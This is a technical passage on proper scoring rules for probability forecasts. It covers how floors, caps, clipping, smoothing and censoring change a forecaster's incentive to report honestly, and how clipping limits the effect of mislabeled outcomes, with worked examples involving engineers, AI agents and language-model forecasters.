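An example in Liu and Saona (2026), *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, shows the opposite incentive. An analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success is paid 100 × (1 − Brier loss). An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% earns 75 either way, so a sufficiently cautious analyst will report 50% despite the lower average.

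A human forecaster's risk aversion might therefore offset part of the incentive to round. Armantier and Treich tested for risk aversion by asking people about the outcomes of rolling two ten-sided dice. Higher payments pushed people's reports significantly further from their true beliefs, in line with risk aversion. But there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel, because risk aversion also distorts reports of moderate beliefs, which a floor does not affect, and it never makes a report strictly between 0 and ε better than a report of 0. A model trained to maximize its average score has no such risk aversion.

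Liu and Saona explain that a sponsor who knows how a forecaster values money can make honesty optimal again by applying the reverse transformation to the payments. A floor cannot be reversed, because once scores of −5 and −9 have both become −4.6, no later adjustment can restore the difference. The sponsor has to start with a rule whose scores never reach the floor. Liu and Saona do this in their own design by considering only payments between 0 and 1 and looking for the best proper rule within those limits.

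A floor can exist even when the rules don't state one. If a sponsor pays by the log score but cannot collect more than the forecaster's savings, that limit on losses also limits the deterrent against reporting 0%.

### Capping the Brier loss

The Brier loss for a yes-or-no event never exceeds 1, so it needs no cap to stay finite. A scorer might still cap it to limit the effect of a few badly wrong forecasts, and the cap creates the same kind of incentive as a floor on the log score.

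Let c be the cap, and consider beliefs below 50%. A report of 0 loses c if the event happens and nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of pc. If the cap doesn't affect the honest report, its expected loss is p(1 − p), as section 1 showed. Reporting 0 is better when pc is less than p(1 − p), or

p < 1 − c.

If the cap does affect the honest report, both reports lose c when the event happens, but the honest report loses p² when it doesn't, while reporting 0 loses nothing. Reporting 0 is therefore better in this case too. The cap affects the honest report only when p is below 1 − √c, which is smaller than 1 − c, so the condition p < 1 − c covers both cases.

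A cap of 0.81 on the Brier score takes effect at reports below 10%, because (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, but it distorts reports for beliefs up to 19%. For a belief of 15%, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.1275, while a report of 0% has an expected loss of 0.1215. In general, a Brier cap distorts beliefs up to nearly twice the probability at which it takes effect, while a floor on the log score distorts beliefs up to about 2.7 times that probability. The reward for rounding to 0% peaks at 0.009 with this cap, compared with 0.095 for a log score floored at the same 10%.

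With a cap of 0.5, the condition covers every belief below one half, and its mirror image covers every belief above one half, so the best strategy is to report the more likely outcome as certain. Honest reporting would tie with that strategy under the zero-one score, but here it does worse. Someone who believes 30% expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 30% and 0.15 by reporting 0%.

### Smoothing

Adding a constant before taking the logarithm avoids the sudden jump to zero, but it shifts almost every report. The expected score is

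p ln(q + ε) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q + ε).

Setting its slope to zero gives p/(q + ε) = (1 − p)/(1 − q + ε), and solving for q gives the best report:

q = p(1 + 2ε) − ε.

When ε is 0.01, a forecaster who believes 5% should report 4.1%, one who believes 50% should report 50%, and one who believes 95% should report 95.9%. For beliefs below ε/(1 + 2ε), here 0.98%, the formula gives a negative number, so the best available report is 0%.

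Mixing the report with a uniform forecast works the same way. If the uniform forecast has a share λ of the mixture, the scorer takes the logarithm of (1 − λ)q + λ/2. The forecaster does best when this equals her belief, which requires

q = (p − λ/2)/(1 − λ).

When λ is 0.02, a 5% belief becomes a report of 4.08%, and any belief of 1% or less becomes a report of 0%. The two kinds of smoothing create identical incentives when λ = 2ε/(1 + 2ε), because dividing q + ε by 1 + 2ε produces the mixture and changes every score by the same constant.

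Smoothing does less damage than a floor. With λ at 0.02, the most a forecaster can gain by misreporting is about 0.0033, a third of the largest gain with a floor at 1%. A reader who knows the rule, and knows that the forecaster has responded to it, can also recover the forecaster's belief by applying the same smoothing to the report. This fails only for reports of 0% and 100%, because many beliefs lead to each. But a scorer usually can't know which forecasters have adjusted their reports, and smoothing an honest report would distort it.

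Adding ε to each probability changes the best report for likely outcomes more when there are more outcomes. With K outcomes, the best report for an outcome with probability p is p(1 + Kε) − ε, as long as none of the K reports is negative. Suppose a question has ten options, with a favorite at 60% and nine others at about 4.4% each. With ε at 0.01, the best report puts 65% on the favorite and about 3.9% on each of the others. A floor at 1% would leave all ten probabilities unchanged.

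### A general limit on the gain from lying

A designer who wants to keep a floor or cap can calculate how much a seller or forecaster could gain by lying. *LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a marketplace for fine-tuned language models that needed a limit on this gain. Sellers describe their model's writing style as a list of numbers. The platform generates text with the model, measures its style with some error, and adjusts the seller's payment using a quadratic score that rewards agreement between the description and the measurement. A floor on the score protects honest sellers from one unlucky measurement. In simulations with the standard settings, about 73% of sellers at least broke even without the floor, and all of them did with it.

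A floor can only raise scores. Let η(q) be the average amount by which it raises the score of report q. The ordinary proper score already imposes an expected penalty for misreporting, so

gain from reporting q = η(q) − η(p) − ordinary penalty for reporting q.

Neither subtracted amount can be negative, so the gain is at most η(q), the expected amount cut off at the false report. Shen and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for their quadratic score, but the reasoning applies to any proper score with finite expected values.

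If the Brier loss is capped at c, a forecaster can gain at most 1 − c on average by misreporting its belief, whatever that belief is, because the uncapped loss never exceeds 1. Suppose the cap is 0.81 and the forecaster believes an event has a 5% chance. If it reports 0% and the event happens, the cap reduces its loss from 1 to 0.81. It expects this 5% of the time, so it gains at most 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095 on average by reporting 0% instead of 5%. The actual gain is 0.0024.

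The bound is useless for the log score at a report of 0%. If the event happens, the floor replaces minus infinity with a finite number, so the expected amount cut off is infinite. The ordinary penalty is also infinite, so the formula subtracts one infinity from another. Even at a report of one in a million, with a floor at 1% and a belief of 2%, the bound is 0.184, about thirty times the true gain of 0.0059. Comparing the expected scores directly, as above, works better for a floored log score.

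Shen and colleagues calculate that in the marketplace, with the standard settings, the floor changes an honest seller's score only about 3 times in 100,000. But the bound depends on how often the floor affects false reports. If a seller claimed the exact opposite of the model's true style, their raw scores would average −3, and the floor would nearly always raise the score to −0.2. An honest seller averages 1, so lying still scores much worse. (Sellers may also exaggerate to attract buyers, which no scoring rule alone prevents.) Forecasts of rare events are more vulnerable, because an honest forecaster's score falls to or near the floor whenever the event happens.

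### The best report under each rule

The table shows which report has the best expected score for each of four beliefs. Clipping and flooring use ε = 1%. Smoothing either adds 0.01 or mixes in a 2% share of the uniform forecast. The first Brier cap is 0.9801, which takes effect at a report of 1%.

| Operation | Proper? | Belief 0.1% | Belief 1% | Belief 2% | Belief 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log or Brier, unbounded | Strictly | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
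| Log, report clipped | Weakly | Any from 0% to 1% | Any from 0% to 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Log, score floored | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Log, constant added | No | 0% | 0.02% | 1.04% | 4.10% |
| Log, mixed with uniform | No | 0% | 0% | 1.02% | 4.08% |
| Brier, capped at 0.9801 | No | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Brier, capped at 0.81 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

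## Can a bounded score still be strictly proper?

A bounded score can be strictly proper. The Brier score is one example, and its loss for a yes-or-no event always lies between 0 and 1. But under any bounded proper rule, rounding a tiny probability down to zero raises a forecaster's average loss very little.

The spherical score is also bounded. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It divides the probability given to what happened by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of all the outcomes. If the engineer reports a 2% chance of a server failure, that square root is 0.980, so she scores 0.020 if the server fails and 0.9998 if it stays up.

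The beta family contains many more bounded rules. Its weight at a decision threshold of t is

w(t) = t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1),

where the designer chooses α and β. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* shows that any positive α and β give a strictly proper rule with a finite worst penalty. Setting both to 1 gives half the Brier loss, and letting both shrink towards 0 gives the log score. With both at ½, the weight grows without limit near a threshold of zero, just as the log weight does, but slowly enough that the total stays finite. The worst possible loss is then 1.57.

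A strictly proper rule can still give almost no incentive to report probabilities near zero accurately. The same paper tests a rule with α = 2 and β = 4, chosen to emphasize mistakes by AI agents that overstate their chance of success. The rule's weight peaks at a threshold of 25% and falls to zero at 0%. Rounding a 0.1% belief down to zero adds less than a billionth to the expected loss, compared with a worst possible loss of 1/30.

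*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that any bounded, strictly convex function also produces a strictly proper scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event, the function is a curve that bends upward as the belief goes from 0 to 1. A report's score is the height of the tangent to the curve at that report, measured at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is the tangent's height at the forecaster's belief. Tangents lie below the curve except where they touch it, so the expected score is highest when the report matches the belief. However, a bounded curve can still give an unbounded score. The log score's curve stays between −0.69 and 0, but it becomes vertical at both ends, so a tangent near one end can be arbitrarily low at the other.

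### Capping the weight instead of the loss

Report clipping removes the log score's weight on thresholds below 1% and above 99%. A designer can instead keep the weight there constant at about 101, its value at 1%. More generally, for a cutoff a, the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)) for thresholds t between a and 1 − a, and 1/(a(1 − a)) for all other thresholds.

Putting this weight into the integrals from section 2 gives a rule with two parts. Between a and 1 − a, it is the ordinary log loss minus a constant, about 0.005 when a is 1%. For a report q below a, it is

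loss if the event happens = ln((1 − a)/a) + a/(2(1 − a)) + ((1 − q)² − (1 − a)²)/(2a(1 − a))

loss if it does not = q²/(2a(1 − a)).

Apart from the constants that join the parts together, this is the Brier loss multiplied by 1/(2a(1 − a)), or about 50 when a is 1%. Reports above 1 − a work the same way in reverse. The worst possible loss comes from reporting 0 for an event that happens, and simplifies to

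ln((1 − a)/a) + 1/(1 − a).

When a is 1%, that is 5.6, compared with 4.6 for report clipping at the same point. The table shows the loss when the server fails.

| Report | Log loss | Log loss, report clipped at 1% | Capped weight, a = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ∞ | 4.605 | 5.605 |
| 0.1% | 6.908 | 4.605 | 5.504 |
| 0.5% | 5.298 | 4.605 | 5.101 |
| 1% | 4.605 | 4.605 | 4.600 |
| 2% | 3.912 | 3.912 | 3.907 |

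The weight is positive everywhere, so the rule is strictly proper. Under this rule, the model from section 2 no longer gets stuck reporting 0.1% for a 30% risk, because the gradient pushes its report up. The gradient's magnitude never exceeds 101.

*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) bounds the log loss in a similar way, to limit the influence of mislabeled training examples. It replaces the curve −ln r with a straight line wherever r, the probability given to the correct label, is below 1/τ. With τ = 100, the largest loss is ln 100 + 1, also about 5.6. But for a low report, this changes only the loss when the event happens, while the capped-weight rule changes both losses together. A model with a belief below 1/(1 + τ), here 0.99%, therefore does best by reporting 0. Menon and colleagues prove that, for large enough τ, the model's outputs can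 be translated back into probabilities. Beliefs below 0.99% cannot be told apart, however, because they all lead to the same output.

### Why the wrong answers have to count

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score and the capped-weight rule depend only on r, the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper rule that depends only on r, apart from rescaling. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966 for smooth scoring functions.

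Suppose the score is f(r), and a forecaster believes three outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Moving a tiny amount h of reported probability from the second outcome to the first changes the expected score by

h(p₁f′(p₁) − p₂f′(p₂)).

If honest reporting is optimal, shifting a little reported probability between two outcomes can't raise the expected score in either direction, so p₁f′(p₁) must equal p₂f′(p₂). This holds for any two probabilities whose sum is less than 1, since a third outcome can take the rest. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 can't occur together, but each can occur with 0.1, so xf′(x) must have the same value at both. Therefore xf′(x) is some constant k for every x between 0 and 1, and f(x) equals k ln x plus a constant, which has no lower bound.

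With two outcomes, p₂ is always 1 − p₁, so the argument links the slope at p only to the slope at 1 − p. Many bounded rules are therefore still possible.

The proof relies on slopes, but with more than two outcomes, corners and jumps are ruled out anyway. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that if the score always improves as r increases, and honesty is the unique best report, the function has to be smooth. With two outcomes, jumps are allowed. McCutcheon's example adds 3 to the Brier loss when r is below 1/3, and 1 when it is between 1/3 and 2/3. The rule is still strictly proper because the added losses are those of an extra group of users whose decision thresholds are exactly 1/3 and 2/3.

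No choice of floor or added constant can make a bounded log score strictly proper on a multiple-choice question. A bounded, strictly proper rule must also depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the wrong answers. The capped-weight rule can do this by treating each option as a separate yes-or-no question and adding the losses.

McCutcheon thinks this is a serious defect. Suppose someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a 70% chance. Amy gives 10% to tails and then a six, and 20% to tails and then another number, while Beatrice gives 15% to each. The coin lands heads. Under the Brier score summed over outcomes, Amy's loss is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135. Amy does worse only because of her forecast for the die, which was never rolled.

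A ranking based on a few questions can depend heavily on whether the quadratic or log score is used, but averaging over many questions removes most of the disagreement. Bickel rescored five years of a Stanford decision analysis exam, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four answers per question. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.906 to 0.999 on individual questions and was 0.991 on the whole exam. In an earlier experiment by Staël von Holstein, 72 people forecast stock prices using five categories, and the correlation fell as low as 0.768 in one session.

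The economist Reinhard Selten criticized the log score for making a wrong zero "an unforgivable sin". He also objected that the choice between reporting 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ can decide which of two theories scores better, though forecasters rarely have good grounds for that choice. McCutcheon replies that the penalties are mild for anyone who avoids an exact zero. If a forecaster reports a chance of one in a trillion and the event happens, the penalty is only about 28. If the true chance that a coin lands on its edge is 10⁻⁵, reporting 10⁻¹⁰ instead adds only about 0.0001 to the expected loss. This is a good defense of the log score for a careful forecaster, but it is less help to someone scoring software that outputs exact zeros.

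McCutcheon's practical argument concerns forecasts with a huge number of possible outcomes. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors, for example, has 2⁶³ possible brackets. To compute the log score, a forecaster needs only to give a probability for each match as it comes up, because the logarithms add up to the score for the whole bracket. The Brier score for the whole bracket would require a probability for every possible bracket. Adding up Brier scores match by match is still proper, but it is a different rule and can rank forecasters differently from the whole-bracket Brier score.

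*Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) studies a compromise in which the score may depend on the probabilities of the actual outcome and its designated neighbors. This allows proper rules other than the log score, but still requires some information about the probabilities of outcomes that didn't occur.

### The cost of rounding to zero

Take any bounded proper score, and let its range be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. Suppose a forecaster believes p but reports 0. If the event doesn't happen, a report of 0 scores at least as well as a report of p. Otherwise someone certain that the event won't happen would have a reason to report p, and the rule would not be proper. So honesty can only pay off when the event happens. That has probability p, and the payoff is at most the full range. Therefore

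expected cost of rounding p down to 0 ≤ p × range.

The next table applies this to a belief of 0.1%.

| Rule | Range | Most that rounding could cost | What rounding costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Beta, α = β = ½ | 1.57 | 0.0016 | 0.00004 |
| Log, weight capped at a = 1% | 5.61 | 0.0056 | 0.00005 |
| Log, report clipped at 1% | 4.60 | 0.0046 | 0 |
| Log | Infinite | No limit | Infinite |

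Multiplying a score by a constant strengthens the incentive but widens the score's range by the same factor. Suppose a sponsor wants rounding 0.1% down to zero to cost the forecaster one cent on average. The gap between the best and worst payments would have to be $10,000 under the Brier score, about $1,100 under the capped-weight rule, and about $370 under the beta rule. No proper rule could do it with a gap of less than $10.

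A rule can come close to that $10 by concentrating its weight at one threshold. Suppose the score depends only on whether the report is above or below 0.01%. Rounding a 0.1% belief to zero then costs 90% of the theoretical maximum. This rule is only weakly proper, but adding a small multiple of the Brier score makes it strictly proper. But the combined rule gives almost no incentive to distinguish 1% from 30%, so a designer with a fixed score range has to decide which distinctions to reward. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) makes this choice explicit by looking for the proper rule that does best on a stated objective, and finds that standard choices such as the quadratic rule can be very far from optimal.

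### Telling forecasters apart

A rule can give a strong incentive and still be a poor way to tell from past results who was honest. Suppose servers fail on 0.1% of days. One engineer reports 0.1% every day, and another reports 0.01%. Under the log score, the honest engineer's average advantage is 0.0014 per day, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.073. The average difference reaches two standard errors after

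(2 × 0.073 / 0.0014)² ≈ 11,000 days.

Under the Brier score, the average advantage is 0.00000081 and the standard deviation is 0.000057, so telling the two engineers apart takes about 20,000 days. Both figures are more than a thousand times smaller than under the log score, but the number of days is less than double. The capped-weight rule also needs about 20,000 days, because below 1% it equals the Brier score multiplied by 50. If reports are clipped at 1%, the two engineers always tie.

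The log score's lead here is also less general than it looks. Both engineers repeat a single forecast, so either score only compares the number of failures with a break-even point. For the log score, that point is a failure rate of 0.039%, and for the Brier score it is 0.055%. A true rate of 0.1% is further from the log score's break-even point, which makes the log score quicker. If the true rate were 0.01%, the engineer reporting 0.01% would be the honest one, and the same calculation gives about 4,700 days for the log score and 2,000 for the Brier score. (At these sample sizes there would usually be no failures at all, so two standard errors is only a rough guide.)

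The Brier score has a much bigger problem when the questions are mixed. Suppose the engineers also answer, for each rare-failure question, one about an event with a 50% chance, and one engineer reports 47.5% while the other reports 52.5%. Neither engineer gains on average because the errors are equally bad, but the errors add noise to the comparison.

| Rule | Rare questions needed alone | Rare questions needed in the mixed set |
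|---|---|---|
| Log | 11,000 | 31,000 |
| Log, weight capped at 1% | 20,000 | 24 million |
| Brier | 20,000 | 15 billion |

Under the Brier score, the noise from the middling questions is nearly a thousand times larger than the noise from the rare-failure questions, and it hides the honest engineer's advantage. The simple remedy is to score the rare-failure questions separately, which brings the figure for the Brier score back to 20,000, provided the scorer chooses the questions before knowing the outcomes.

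### Scoring only the outcomes that matter

Choosing which forecasts to score after the outcomes are known causes a different problem. If a scorer looks only at days when the server failed, the engineer scores best by reporting 100% every morning. People make a similar selection after a disaster, when they look for whoever predicted it. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over warnings before the quake, although the scientists were later acquitted.

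*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each partly predictable and partly noise. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, and an unconditional forecaster always reported the long-run distribution. An extremist also knew the predictable part but shifted every forecast up by 2.5. The table gives each forecaster's average log loss. The last column uses censoring, explained below, to focus on outcomes above 1.64.

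| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All outcomes, censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster on the highest 5% of outcomes. This advantage disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster can then predict the extremes.

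Multiplying the score by a weight that depends on the outcome has the same flaw. If an outcome y has true probability g(y) and weight w(y), a forecaster does best by reporting probabilities proportional to w(y)g(y). Ignoring some outcomes just means giving them a weight of zero. (The threshold weight avoids the problem because it applies to users' decision thresholds, which don't depend on what happened.)

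The econometricians Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed a solution in 2011, called the *censored* score. The scorer merges all the outcomes outside the region of interest into a single outcome, "elsewhere", adds up their probabilities, and takes the log score of the resulting forecast. If the outcome falls inside the region, the forecaster is scored on the probability of that exact outcome. If it falls outside, the forecaster is scored on the total probability of "elsewhere", so exaggerating the chance of an extreme outcome worsens the score when no extreme outcome occurs.

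*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the forecast with the better log score is worse on the outcome of interest. A vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws silver. Jim believes the numbers are one, four and one, while his friend Pam believes they are two, one and three. Pam's expected log score is better by 0.20 because she is right about the blue balls, but Jim is exactly right about his chance of winning.

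Scoring only the draws that produce silver would favor Pam again, because she overestimates the chance of silver, and someone who believed all six balls were silver would do even better. *Conditioning* instead rescales the probabilities inside the region so that they add up to 1. Here the region contains only silver, so Jim and Pam both end up with 100% and tie. Censoring merges orange and blue, which leaves Jim with the correct 1/6 chance of silver and Pam with 1/3, so Jim's expected score is better by 0.07.

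De Punder and colleagues prove that this works for strictly proper rules in general. If the scorer censors both the forecast and the outcome before applying the rule, all forecasts that match the true probabilities inside the region tie for the best expected score, and every other forecast does worse. With rules that measure distance between outcomes, the scorer has to choose carefully where to place "elsewhere". The scorer can also repair conditioning by adding a second score for the total probability inside the region.

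The censored log score is still unbounded, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an outcome inside the region scores minus infinity if that outcome occurs. A scorer who wants a bound can apply the Brier score to the censored forecast instead.

Researchers disagree about how useful weighted scores are for comparing forecasts. Lerch and colleagues tested whether scores could tell a correct normal distribution from an incorrect one with heavier tails. When they focused on extreme outcomes, the ordinary log score often did this better than the weighted scores. One of their two forecasts is correct everywhere, so outcomes outside the region of interest also help to identify it. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) responds that a forecast can be good inside the region and poor outside it, and the ordinary score would then count errors the user doesn't care about.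 De Punder and colleagues prove that the test based on the censored log score is the most powerful when the competing hypotheses specify the forecast only inside the region. A scorer who cares about the whole forecast therefore has little reason to censor it.

Sometimes the scorer has to truncate a forecast because observation stops early. If an engineer forecasts how many days a server will last, and monitoring ends after 30, nobody can check how she divided her probability between failure on day 40 and failure on day 400. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) cuts off the forecast where observation ends, and shows that a strictly proper rule remains strictly proper for the part of the forecast before the cutoff. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) takes the same approach to survival forecasts.

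Cutting off only the outcome changes what the forecaster should report. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* includes an online shopping test in which 145 of 308 attempts by AI agents ran out of steps before the result was known. The paper's simplified score counts these attempts as failures, so the best report, as the paper acknowledges, is the chance of succeeding before the cutoff, which can be much lower than the chance of succeeding eventually.

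### Paying for better forecasts

So far the forecaster's belief has been fixed, but a good enough reward might persuade her to investigate further. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg studied which proper rules best encourage this. *Will it Rain Tomorrow?* (Noarov, 2020) describes an expert who can simulate tomorrow's weather as often as she likes, at a cost of c per simulation. She starts with no idea of the chance of rain, and stops when another simulation would add less than c to her expected score.

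After n simulations, one more moves her estimate by roughly 1/n, and the expected benefit is about p(1 − p)w(p)/(2n²), where w is the threshold weight. Setting this equal to c gives the number of simulations she runs:

n ≈ √(p(1 − p)w(p)/(2c)).

For the log score, w(p) is 1/(p(1 − p)), so p cancels out and the expert runs the same number of simulations whether the chance of rain is 50% or 0.1%. Under the Brier score the weight is constant, and she runs about a sixteenth as many at 0.1% as at 50%. The capped-weight rule falls between the two. With a set to 1%, she runs about a third as many simulations at 0.1% as she would under the log score.

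To compare rules fairly, the three researchers rescale them so that an expert who knows the true chance earns the same on average under each rule, and an expert who honestly reports 50% expects to earn nothing. They then look for the rule with the smallest average error when all chances of rain are equally likely and simulations are very cheap. According to their formula, the average error is about 3% above the minimum for the log score and 11% above it for the Brier score. The gap is modest because most of these chances are far from 0% or 100%.

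As t approaches zero, the best rule's weight grows in proportion to t^(−1.4), faster than the log score's 1/t. Its penalty for reporting 0% for an event that then happens is therefore infinite, as it is under the log score. A sponsor who has to limit payments cannot use this rule, and will get less careful research on rare events than on common ones.

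## When does clipping improve the measurement?

Clipping can improve a measurement when some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. The earlier sections assumed that every server recorded as failed had failed. If the monitoring system sometimes raises a false alarm, one bad record can outweigh more than a hundred good forecasts under the log score, and clipping the score limits that record's effect.

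### What wrong records reward

Suppose the monitoring system records the wrong outcome with probability η, whatever actually happened. Statisticians call these errors label noise. If the engineer believes the server will fail with probability p, the record can show a failure because the server failed and the system noticed, which has probability (1 − η)p, or because the server stayed up and the system was wrong, which has probability η(1 − p). Together these come to

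η + (1 − 2η)p.

This is now the best report under both the log score and the Brier score, because both are strictly proper and so give the best expected score to a report that equals the probability of the outcome the scorer checks. With η at 2%, a belief of 0.1% becomes a report of 2.1%, and a belief of 10% becomes 11.6%. An engineer who believes 0.1% and reports it instead of 2.1% adds 0.044 to her expected log loss but only 0.0004 to her expected Brier loss.

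Errors on this scale are realistic. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites an error rate of 1–5% for questions resolved by an AI search tool, and notes that the prediction platform Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or controversial ways. The 1–5% figure comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Its resolver was more than 95% accurate, and half of the discrepancies came from contradictory information online.

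*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent measurement. AI agents resolved 1,499 questions, and an expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random 100 of them. Of those 100, the agents had answered two wrongly, one in each direction, and had resolved two more that they should have cancelled. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

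The direction of a resolver's errors matters as much as their rate. Clipping probabilities near 0% is justified only if the resolver sometimes records events that didn't happen. If it misses 2% of real events but never records a false one, a system that believes an event has a 0.1% chance learns to report 0.098%, which doesn't need clipping. Bosse and colleagues found that obscure events are among the hardest to resolve, because an agent that finds no news of an event may wrongly conclude that it didn't happen.

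### What a forecaster gains by clamping

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* calculates how much a forecaster gains by clamping its reports to between t and 1 − t. The forecaster knows the true probabilities, which are spread evenly from 0 to 1. This is a deliberately hard test for clamping, because few questions have probabilities near 0 or 1, where noise does the most harm.

A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an average log loss of ½ + η. Clamping changes this to

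½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t).

The slope is zero when 1/(1 − t) = 1 + 2η, which gives

t = 2η/(1 + 2η), with a gain of 2η − ln(1 + 2η).

When η is 2%, the best t is about 3.8%, which lowers the average loss by about 0.0008, from 0.5200 to 0.5192. When η is 5%, the best t is 9.1%, which lowers the loss by 0.0047.

The best t is nearly twice η because a single report covers every belief from 0 to t. The average belief in that range is t/2, so the event is recorded as happening η + (1 − 2η)t/2 of the time. Setting t equal to that frequency gives the same formula.

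Clamping is a crude response to noise. A forecaster who instead reports η + (1 − 2η)p on each question gains 0.0014 on average, nearly twice as much. Both averages are small only because the probabilities are spread so evenly. On questions with a true probability of 0.1%, raising the report to 3.8% gains 0.039, about fifty times the average gain from clamping.

### The event or the record of the event

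A forecaster who clamps and a scorer who clips do the same arithmetic, but they leave users with different numbers. An engineer who believes the risk of a server failure is 0.1% but clamps her forecast publishes 3.8%, so a colleague who backs up the server at any risk above 2% will do so needlessly. Her published number overstates both the risk she believes and the share of such mornings on which the record would show a failure, which is 2.1%.

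If the scorer does the clipping, the engineer can publish 0.1%, and her colleague can act on it. But noise in the recorded outcomes may still give her a reason to report a higher number. The probability of a recorded failure is never below the noise rate η, so when the clipping threshold ε is no larger than η, clipping leaves her best report unchanged. With η at 2% and ε at 1%, an engineer who believes the probability of failure is 0.1% still does best by reporting 2.1%.

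Clipping greatly reduces the penalty for honesty. Honestly reporting a belief of 0.1% adds 0.044 to the forecaster's expected loss without clipping, 0.0046 with ε at 1%, and only about 0.00002 with ε at 2%. With ε at 5%, honest reports tie for best whenever the belief is below about 3.1%. For a belief of 10%, the best report is still 11.6%.

### Keeping a few records from deciding a ranking

Suppose two engineers answer the same questions. Half the questions concern failures with a true probability of 0.1%, and half concern events with a true probability of 60%. The accurate engineer reports 0.1% and 60%, while the vaguer one reports 2% and 50%. The table shows the accurate engineer's average advantage per question.

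| Score | Wrong records | Rare failures | 60% events | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | None | +0.0162 | +0.0201 | +0.0182 |
| Log | 2% | −0.0440 | +0.0185 | −0.0127 |
| Log, report clipped at 1% | 2% | −0.0046 | +0.0185 | +0.0070 |
| Log, report clipped at 2% | 2% | 0 | +0.0185 | +0.0093 |
| Brier | 2% | −0.0004 | +0.0092 | +0.0044 |

Under the ordinary log score, errors in the records put the vaguer engineer ahead of the accurate one. Clipping restores the right order by keeping the rare-failure questions from outweighing the questions that the records are reliable enough to score. On the rare-failure questions alone, the accurate engineer still loses with a clip at 1% and only ties with a clip at 2%.

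A bound also makes it possible to say how far an average score might be from its long-run value. If n independent losses all lie within a range of width B, Hoeffding's inequality says that their average is within

B × √(ln 40 / 2n)

of the long-run average with a probability of at least 95%. For 1,000 forecasts, that margin is 0.04 for the Brier score, 0.20 for log loss clipped at 1%, and 0.30 for log loss clipped at 0.1%. Without a bound, B is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing, because a rare, enormous loss may simply not have turned up yet.

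*Calibrate, Don't Curate*, which compares panels of AI judges that pick the better of two answers, uses clipping because its proofs need a bounded loss for standard error bounds to apply. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the full panel had a log loss of 0.006, against 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. Each evaluation used about 930 comparisons. With reports clipped at 0.1%, one confident error adds 6.9 to the total loss and 0.007 to the average, as much as the gap between the panels. An unclipped report of one in a billion would add 0.022 to the average. Clipping therefore limits the influence of one bad label but doesn't remove it. The paper also repeats the comparison over 100 random splits of the data, but a bad label would still appear in about half of the evaluations.

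The bounded training losses in sections 3 and 4 limit the influence of mislabeled examples in the same way. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) instead limits the size of the classifier's raw outputs. Both methods work best when most of the surprising labels are wrong. If 2% of labels are wrong, about 95% of recorded failures are false when the true probability of failure is 0.1%, but only 28% are false when it is 5%. Ignoring recorded failures in the second case would mostly discard real ones.

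### Modelling the noise

A scorer who knows η can apply the noise to the forecast before scoring it, by replacing the report q with η + (1 − 2η)q and taking the log score against the record. The expected score is highest when the adjusted report equals η + (1 − 2η)p, which happens when q = p, so the engineer does best by reporting what she believes about the event. The loss is also bounded, at 3.9 when η is 2%. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives a general version of this result.

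The formula is the same as smoothing by mixing, with ε equal to η. Mixing rewards exaggeration when the records are correct, as Section 3 showed, but it rewards honesty when they are wrong at exactly the rate η used in the formula. In the example above, it puts the accurate engineer ahead by 0.0053 on rare failures and 0.0119 overall, which are larger leads than either clip gives.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct the score instead of the forecast. When both kinds of error are equally likely, their formula is

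[(1 − η) × score for the recorded outcome − η × score for the opposite outcome] / (1 − 2η).

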